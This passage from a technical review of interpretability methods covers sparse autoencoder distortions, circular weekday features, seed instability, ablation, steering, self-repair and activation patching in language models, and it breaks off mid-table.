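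The L1 penalty helps only with the positive correlation. In that case, a latent for feature 1 that also responds to feature 2 will sometimes fire when feature 1 is absent, which adds to the penalty. In a hierarchy, feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so mixing it in causes no extra firing.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new ones. They subtracted the change expected along random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case, adding a latent for web page style sheets removed part of that latent's direction from an older latent for "rel", an attribute used to link to style sheets and other files.

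The three distortions affect a causal test in different ways.

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Several latents divide up one feature's cases | A specific latent also carries a general feature | A latent carries part of a feature that has no latent |
| Main pressure | More latents, fewer active at once | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Worse | Better |
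| Removing the latent that seems to match the feature | Affects only some cases | Does nothing where the feature is absorbed | Also removes part of another feature |

Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activation from small subsets of their latents, have the same tradeoff. Using these subsets discourages absorption but increases hedging, because each subset is a narrow dictionary. Giving the smaller subsets less weight in the loss improved several measures of quality, but the researchers do not expect it to remove both problems, since the right balance may differ for each latent.

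### How many latents should be active

A dictionary can have enough latents and still hedge if too few of them may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an autoencoder on data with five features, two of which were active on average, starting from the correct solution. When the autoencoder was allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents, training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each acquired a component of it. When the correlation was negative, the component was also negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly acquire a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature if the two rarely appear together.

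A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average, and limited the dictionary to five active latents. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, which would have led them to reject the correct dictionary here.

Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents stayed correct. It may do more damage in other settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 known features in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when L0 was 20 active latents, but 23.4% when it was 50.

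Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated this number from the average overlap between decoder directions. In their toy models, the overlap was smallest when L0, the average number of latents active per input, was correct. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used a few latents to detect concepts also worked best near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their latents probably mix correlated features more than necessary.

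The figure of 200 is less certain than the finding that L0 can be too low. In one Gemma layer, the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. In another, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. The earlier work on absorption found that Gemma's cleanest first-letter latents came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. That work used a single task with one latent per letter, whereas the later study used over 100 tasks. The best L0 may depend on the feature someone is looking for.

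### Days of the week

Some latents are active together because they represent a single feature that requires more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, including circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year.

One way for a dictionary to represent a circle is with four latents, which point along the positive and negative halves of two axes. They can reconstruct any point on the circle with at most two active at a time. If the circle represents the days of the week, evenly spaced with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees and has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78). Removing the latent for the positive half of the second axis leaves (0.62, 0), which points towards Monday. A researcher who did this might say that the latent means "Tuesday",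 although it is also active for Wednesday and Thursday.

Alternatively, the dictionary can have a latent for each day. This needs seven latents but has a lower L1 penalty, since a single latent of strength 1 replaces two whose strengths sum to as much as 1.41. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution "tiling" and the shared set of axes "capture". (A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional structure such as a circle.) The paper found that dictionaries trained on real models mix the two. In this mixture, which it calls "dilution", some latents respond to narrow ranges of values and others to broad ones, and several redundant latents are often active for the same value.

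Latents that jointly capture a curved feature, such as a circle, tend to fire together. When each latent instead covers a different part of the curve, the others tend not to fire when one does. Bhalla and colleagues therefore search for groups of latents whose activations have either strong positive or strong negative relationships, and find curved features that comparing only the latents' directions can miss.

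Researchers disagree about whether the weekday circle is continuous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that it respects a continuous notion of time, so early on Tuesday would lie closer to Monday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

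They also moved activations around the circle at layer 2 and measured the output. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother change, which may explain why earlier experiments suggested a continuum. Their interpretation of the layer 2 result assumes that small changes to the activations the model normally produces have little effect, and they say that this needs more work.

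If weekdays are seven separate states, one latent per day describes them well rather than fragmenting them. This reasoning would not apply to colour or temperature, which have no natural list of separate values. It is also not settled what models use the circle for. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. However, a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues cite, reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

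### Measuring co-activation in a trained dictionary

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine overlap and co-activation in a single number, the effective interference between latents $i$ and $j$:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

where the directions have length 1, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Two latents with an overlap of 0.5 that fire together on 1% of tokens, each at strength 1, have an interference of 0.005. So do two latents with the same overlap that fire together on 0.01% of tokens at strength 10. The average is the same, but on a token where the second pair fires, the interaction is a hundred times larger.

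Costa and Tolooshams trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with about 40 latents active per token. An average pair would then be active together on about six tokens in a million. This average depends almost entirely on the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents, so the pairs that depart from it are the informative ones.

The squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of each latent's own contribution and the interactions between pairs of latents. If two latents of strength 1 overlap by 0.5, the squared length is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$, and the interaction accounts for a third of it. In the dictionaries whose encoders had their own directions, the absolute values of the interactions added up to 40–50% of the squared length. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, leaving a net 15–25%. Splitting a reconstruction into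 separate amounts for each latent would therefore hide a large part that comes from pairs.

Much of this pattern depended on the design of the autoencoder. In the strictest version, each latent's encoder had to point in the same direction as its decoder, with a fixed length and no bias. Latents that were often strongly active together then ended up nearly perpendicular. Overlap across the whole dictionary still grew during training, mostly between latents that were rarely active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) makes the same point about dictionaries in general, which can contain closely aligned latents as long as these do not fire on the same input.

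When Costa and Tolooshams relaxed any one of the restrictions, some latents that fired together began to point in similar directions. If the encoder and decoder have separate directions, a latent's encoder direction can be at right angles to its neighbour's decoder direction even when the two decoder directions are similar. All these dictionaries described the same activations from the same network, so the angle between two co-active latents depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

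### Dictionaries that disagree

The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

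Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. The standard for reappearing was lenient, since it required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes.

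Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their automatically generated descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable latents were not simply noise, because in different runs they spanned much the same region of activation space, although they divided it differently. For example, three latents 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct any point on a circle with positive strengths. A second set, rotated by 60 degrees, works equally well, but each of its latents has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest latent in the first set, so none counts as having reappeared under the 0.7 rule. Bhalla and colleagues offer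 the same explanation for disagreement between seeds. For such features, a claim about the whole plane should still hold after retraining, but a claim about a single latent may not.

### Latents that may act in combination

The decoder adds latents, so it can't represent a meaning that exists only in their combination. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy alongside "birthday" and anxiety alongside "diagnosis". If the network represents the combination separately, some of an autoencoder's reconstruction error should depend on products of the latents' strengths.

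Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from its latents. The second model used a weighted sum of the latents' strengths and terms for pairs of latents, and it reduced the error by 23.4%. The pairwise terms contributed only 4.5% of that improvement, or about 1% of the original error, and the weighted sum, which involves no interaction, contributed the rest. The comparison used only the 250 strongest latents on each token, although the autoencoder had been trained with 1,024, so some of the improvement may have come from restoring what the omitted latents would have contributed.

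When Claflin trained all the parts together, the pairwise terms contributed more, and on their own gave 16.5% of the total improvement in how closely the model's predictions matched the originals. Claflin also changed one unit from the pairwise part and found that its effect on formal and emotional words was not additive. However, this unit was chosen from 7,500, and the p-value was 0.027, which means chance alone would produce such a result about once in 37 tests. There is some evidence that latents interact, but not that interactions account for much of what dictionaries miss.

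### Network, data or dictionary?

When two latents fire together, the network may be combining two features, the text may contain both features, or the dictionary may have split one feature into two. How often the latents fire together doesn't distinguish these cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore classify co-activation as weak evidence that a latent has a role in the model's computation.

Retraining the dictionary on the same activations can reveal some of the patterns that come from the dictionary rather than the network. A pair of latents that appears with only one seed or one type of encoder is a poor candidate for a pair of features. Agreement between dictionaries is less conclusive, because they are all trained on the same network's activations on the same text. They could all contain a pattern that comes entirely from the text, or all absorb the same parent feature because they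 use the same kind of penalty.

Changing the text helps to separate properties of the network from properties of the data. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web passages ending in a day of the week and replaced the day with each of the other six. Activations for the same day were widely scattered across the original passages, mostly because the preceding words moved all seven days together. Without the replacements, this scatter might have been mistaken for many positions between the days. Subtracting the shared movement reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven distinct clusters.

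When one feature implies another, no text can contain the first without the second, so comparing texts cannot show what the first does alone. For example, every passage that contains the word "short" contains a word that starts with S, so only a change made inside the network can show what "short" does without its first letter.

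## Switching features off and turning them up

A researcher can change a feature inside the network, such as the first letter of "short", by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or by steering, which adds to it. Both methods can mislead, because removing a feature the model uses may barely change the output, while adding a vector the model never uses may change it a lot.

### Choosing a replacement value

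Researchers can't simply delete an activation, because later layers need some number to work with. The number they choose determines what the experiment measures.

| Edit | New value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What would the output be if this component added nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | What if it added its usual amount, whatever the input? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, often a random one | What if it carried information about a different input? |
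| Steering | Its old value plus a chosen amount | What does the model do with more of this, or less? |

(Activation patching is a close relative of resample ablation in which the researcher picks the other input deliberately.)

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same for most latents, because a latent that is rarely active has an average close to zero. For example, a latent that is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10 has an average activation of 0.1. The two methods can differ much more for neurons, whose average can be far from zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, and later layers use the difference. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5, which removes the information. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which makes every statement look far more false to later layers than any real false statement does.

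Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these edits on one scale. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, then setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example above, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −5 and the false statement a dose of +5. Zero ablation is meant to remove the signal, but here it reverses the signal on the true statement and makes it five times as strong on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but pairs with similar activations can still receive large doses, because $\Delta$ is in the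 denominator. So experimenters who use the standard ablations don't control the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt.

### Editing one latent without damaging the rest

Latents bring a further problem, because a dictionary never reconstructs an activation perfectly. If $z$ is the list of latent strengths, $D$ the matrix of their directions and $b$ a constant vector, then

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. To ablate a latent, a researcher changes its entry in $z$ to zero, which gives a new list $z'$. The obvious next step is to replace $h$ with the reconstruction $b + Dz'$. But this changes the activation by $D(z'-z) - e$, so the experiment removes the error along with the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

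$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

When a single latent $i$ goes to zero, this just subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation.

Suppose removing the latent lowers the right answer's logit by 0.5 and removing the error lowers it by 1.2. If the effects add, replacing $h$ with the edited reconstruction lowers the logit by 1.7, of which 1.2 comes from removing the error. The same method would give a drop of 1.2 for a latent with no effect. A null edit, in which $z' = z$, reveals the problem because it should leave the output unchanged.

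The reconstruction error can be much larger than the edit. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary whose reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations. At a similarity of 0.89, the error is at least 46% as long as the activation. One of the paper's main edits removed 5.7% of the activation's length, so dropping the error as well would have added an unintended change about eight times as large.

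*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used the error-preserving edit on groups of latents linked to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing nine latents cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the drop depended on which latents were removed. The loss ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points, depending on the task and the dictionary.

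Even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be one the model could not produce by itself. The word "short" always starts with S, so an activation for "short" without the starts-with-S component may be unlike any that the later layers received in training. Their response to it may therefore reveal little about how they normally process the word.

### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

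Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the latents that a probe reads also affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as true or false. They used a published probe that separates true from false statements at layer 20. Given one true and one false statement, the probe scores the true one higher 98% of the time.

The researchers ranked the dictionary's 16,384 latents in two ways. One ranking used the absolute value of the dot product between each latent's direction and the probe's direction. The other used gradients to estimate how much a tiny change in the latent's strength would change the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, compared with about 2 of the top 200 expected by chance. The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and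 counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Latents removed | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting how strongly each fires | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Direction closest to the probe's | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Latents that point along the probe's direction moved the probe's reading three times as much as the latents high on both rankings did, but changed half as many answers. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the edits had not broken the model.

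The paper's title looks too strong given the top row of the table. Those 16 latents were chosen using only the probe and the activations, not the model's output, yet they changed the most answers. They changed almost as many as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1%. The probe was therefore a good guide to what the model used when the ranking also accounted for how strongly each latent fired. Tiwari and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to rankings based on direction alone.

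One reason such rankings fail is that a latent can point exactly along the probe but rarely fire. That can't fully explain the failure here, because the 16 best-aligned latents made up 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice as much as the set high on both rankings. Some of them may push towards "True" and others towards "False", so the effects of removing them partly cancel out. Something like this happened when the researchers removed more of the latents high on both rankings, and the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 latents, then fell to 10% with all 126.

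The difference also shrank when they ranked latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Editing latents that ranked high on both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents favoured only by the probe. The edits did not make the model honest. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents seem to make the model more likely to say "True", whether or not "True" is correct.

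### Latents that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) asked whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also cause them. They used two small Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets. A latent might predict errors only because it responds to a difficult topic or a particular prompt format, so they discarded latents that depended heavily on the format, the answer letters, the order of the options or the topic. They also favoured latents whose directions pointed towards the right or wrong answer's logit. This left 55 latents for the main test.

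They edited one latent at a time on up to ten prompts where it was most active. On each prompt, they made five separate edits, setting the latent to zero, setting it to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active latents.

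| Where they made the edit | Average size of change in margin: chosen | Random | Wrong answers corrected: chosen | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.17% | 0.01% |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.16% | 0.35% |

The chosen latents did better than random ones in the question and the options, but at the last token, where the model is about to answer, they moved the margin less than the random ones did. After adjusting for edit size and other differences, the researchers found a clear advantage in moving the margin only in the options.

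The chosen latents' advantage in correcting answers also depends on how corrections are counted. The percentages count each combination of latent and prompt five times, once per edit. In the question and the options together, the 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, out of roughly 3,700 in which the model had been wrong. Random latents corrected the answer in 8 of roughly 2,800 such combinations. These rates, about 0.38% and 0.29%, are much closer than the pooled percentages, which differ threefold. The chosen latents also turned right answers into wrong ones 36 times, about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

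If a latent drove the model towards an answer, raising it further should usually have a larger effect. But the change in margin grew steadily across the three increases in only 51.8% of cases. The direction of the effects was also inconsistent when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

They compared their latents with those picked by an adaptation of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting made-up answers. At the last token, HalluSAE's latents moved the margin by 1.76 logits on average, more than ten times as much as their own latents, but did not correct detectably more answers. Of the latents that HalluSAE's classifier relied on, 95.5% failed the check for format and topic in every setting where the classifier used them. The classifier also predicted errors only slightly better than classifiers built on random latents, scoring 0.775 against 0.761 on a scale where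 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because so many latents predict errors, a latent's ability to predict them is only weak evidence that it causes them.

### Edits that spill onto other features

Interference makes latents harder to edit as well as to read. Adding an amount $\delta$ along a direction $d_i$ changes the reading along another feature's direction $\phi_j$ by

$$\delta\,(\phi_j \cdot d_i)$$

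With an overlap of 0.1, pushing one feature with a strength of 10 raises the other feature's reading by 1, which may be as high as its reading when it is really present. The second feature could then change the output, and the researcher would credit the first. A gentler push may cause less confusion, since small disturbances can fall below the thresholds of later neurons. If two features occur together but their directions are perpendicular, as with Python code and indentation, pushing one doesn't change the other's reading, so an edit can separate them.

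Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce the overlap by training. They first worked out how much it should matter in a simplified model, where the network reads every feature by a dot product and so picks up interference from the rest. They compared the output probabilities after an edit with those that an edit of one feature alone would give. Averaged over features, the squared difference is at most

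$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2\,(d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

Here $d$ is the number of directions, $\mu$ is their average squared overlap, and $\|A\|$ measures how strongly features affect the output. $K$ features are active at a time, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\delta$ is the size of the edit. Less overlap lowers the bound, and doubling the edit quadruples its contribution to the bound. But the dictionary in the experiment had 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so $(d-1)\mu$ can't fall below about 27, however training arranges the directions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to reduce overlap, but it doesn't guarantee a clean edit.

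They further trained a dictionary for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with a penalty on the squared dot products between its directions. They then fixed the directions, placed the dictionary inside the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems. To test the result, they found latents for 12 male first names. Whenever one of these was active, they switched it off and added the latent for another name. They tested every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 tests.

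The new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. By two measures, unwanted changes decreased with the strongest penalty but increased with the two weaker ones. The share of the original wording that survived the swap was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.773 with the strongest, and 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. The latents active during the answer also changed less with the strongest penalty than with none, and more with either weaker penalty.

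Changing "Mike" to another name doesn't alter the arithmetic, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, so unchanged accuracy was a fairly easy test to pass. The method also retrains the model, which could make future edits more precise but can't reveal which feature caused an output of the original model.

### When removing a feature changes little

A feature can help produce an output even if removing it has little effect. In the opening example where a logit was three times the larger of A and B, removing either feature alone changed nothing when both were present. Wang and colleagues reported something similar in GPT-2 small in 2022 and called it backup behaviour.

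McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls after resample ablation with values from 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing an important layer should also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

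In one example from "The Hydra Effect", removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Several later MLP layers also lowered the top answer's logit less than before. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that have backups.

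Rushing and Nanda extended the work to ordinary training text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention block, and found self-repair in later layers of several models. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find the backups. Their main example is the case from GPT-2 small, where the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to this answer, but removing them reduces the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven has 1.9 times the effect of removing each one separately and adding up the results.

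The method measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. It then ranks the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, so the growth is specific to the heads that the backups replace. When they removed the three main heads and held the heads they had found at their original values, the lead fell sharply. However, a researcher has to know the main heads before using the method, and a strong backup may have kept anyone from noticing them.

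It is less clear that another part of the network takes over. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the logit for "True", and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the first adds. Removing the first neuron takes away both the 4 and the −2, so the logit falls by only 2. The later neuron still follows the same rule, but the smaller drop can look like repair. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight and argue that counterweights explain self-repair.

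They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They gave these neurons a range of doses and measured the contribution $E$ of 81 later neurons and other directions. If a backup switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line,

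$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0. Of the 81, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at one half and minus one half fairly well. The researchers had chosen the 81 because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so there could be backups of another kind elsewhere.

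The two explanations may partly describe the same units. If "own" is 2 and $\gamma$ is −2, the unit contributes 0 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and 2 once the signal is gone. This unit would count as a dormant backup under Gong and colleagues' method and as a counterweight under the line. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads from the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary. Seven followed the line, and all of those were counterweights.

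*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured where the repair came from in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, after removing its most important retrieval heads. Part of it came from heads that normally suppress the predicted word and did so less after the removal. With ten heads removed, a net change in all the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. That group could include both parts that replaced the removed heads and more parts that normally suppress the word, so the 0.51 doesn't show how much of the removed heads' work was taken over. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored some heads' weights less precisely, so it doesn't happen only when activations are set to zero.

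Whichever explanation is right, a component can make a large direct contribution even if ablating it has a small effect. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron wrote 4, but ablating it changed the output by only 2. Both numbers are correct, and reporting only one leaves out part of the cause.

Latents can also contribute to the same output without responding to one another. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in sentences like the one about Mary. Removing one lowered its own name's lead by 0.67 logits on average and had almost no effect on other prompts. With fifteen removed together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because most of the fifteen would have been irrelevant to the name in any given prompt.

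### When a large effect comes from an unusual route

Steering can reveal what a latent does when ablation can't, because adding a signal works even if other latents already carry it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas chatbots adopt, uses steering for this reason, after a preliminary check in which removing one latent rarely changed a behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. But if steering changes the output, that shows only that the model can respond to the added direction.

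A direction can correlate with a feature and change the output when added, even if it has no effect on the output for real text. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first tracks whether a review is positive, but no later layer uses it. The second is always zero on real text, but any nonzero value in it would make later layers produce praise. The direction (1, 1) correlates with positive reviews because of the first dimension, and adding it makes the model write praise because of the second. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration of this problem by Makelov and colleagues, who used activation patching.

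Hewitt's counterexamples, the vector that steers towards four tasks at four strengths and the pairs whose sums steer towards an unrelated task, raise a more general doubt about reading a feature's role from what its vector does. Later layers need no elaborate machinery for the first result. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the vector, three neurons can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha-3)$$

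which is 1 when $\alpha$ is 2 and 0 when it is 1, 3 or 4. Other groups of neurons could respond to other strengths. For the second result, it helps to have a neuron that fires only when both vectors are present. Whether Hewitt's vectors work in these ways is unknown, but a researcher who tried one of them at a single strength would have had good evidence for the wrong description.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt found them by gradient descent. Other steering vectors are more closely connected to the model's normal activity. They may come from a feature dictionary, or from taking the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracting the average on texts without it.

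Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. Averages are strange in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better and degrade the text less. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

The reply is stronger as a challenge than as a defence of these particular vectors, since a vector can steer well without being natural. One possible definition would limit edits to values that occur in ordinary runs. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response to an edit was nearly linear while the activation stayed between its values on two real prompts, and levelled off outside that range. This limit might make small edits easier to interpret, but it would exclude many steering experiments, which often use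 much larger edits.

Ordinary steering vectors can also work without clearly matching the model's own features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT and broke the resulting vectors down into dictionary latents. The latent for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The dictionary may cause some of these failures, since splitting and absorption can leave a concept with no single latent that matches it. If the dictionary is sound, most of these vectors change what the model writes about a concept without relying mainly on the latent that represents it.

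## Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes when the model runs on a second input. Steering, by contrast, can push an activation to a value it never reaches on ordinary text. Researchers choose which features to change by choosing the second input, because features that both inputs share stay the same.

### Changing one fact

Suppose we want to know where a model handles the location of the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The procedure has four steps:

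1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP block, with the saved value.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If $m$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", the usual score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Louvre}}}{m_{\text{Colosseum}} - m_{\text{Louvre}}}$$

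A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it produced the full change. If $m$ is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −3 on the Louvre prompt and 2.6 after the patch, the score is 5.6/7, or 0.8.

A patch can also score well merely by disrupting the model's computation. If the disruption made "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely, $m$ would be 0 and the score 0.43. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

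The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the Colosseum prompt were paired with its Italian translation instead of the Louvre prompt, patching would trace the language of the text rather than the landmark. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that encodes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Patching therefore finds causes of the difference between two outputs, which may be only some of the causes of either output.

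This selectivity helps with features that usually occur together. To separate a Python feature from an indentation feature, a researcher could pair a Python program with an equally indented Ruby program.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives another reason to swap activations. Replacing them with zeros or averages can take a network too far from activations it could actually produce. A swapped activation comes from a real run, but its combination with the other activations may still be new. For example, after the patch, one MLP block's output is about the Colosseum while the prompt is about the Louvre.

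### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest the clean prompt and the other one the corrupted prompt. In denoising, they copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns. In noising, they copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see whether the behaviour disappears. The two methods can find different components.

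Suppose features A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the logit of the right answer falls from 3 to 0. The table shows how much of the full change each patch produces.

| How the logit depends on A and B | Restore A only | Restore B only | Corrupt A only | Corrupt B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
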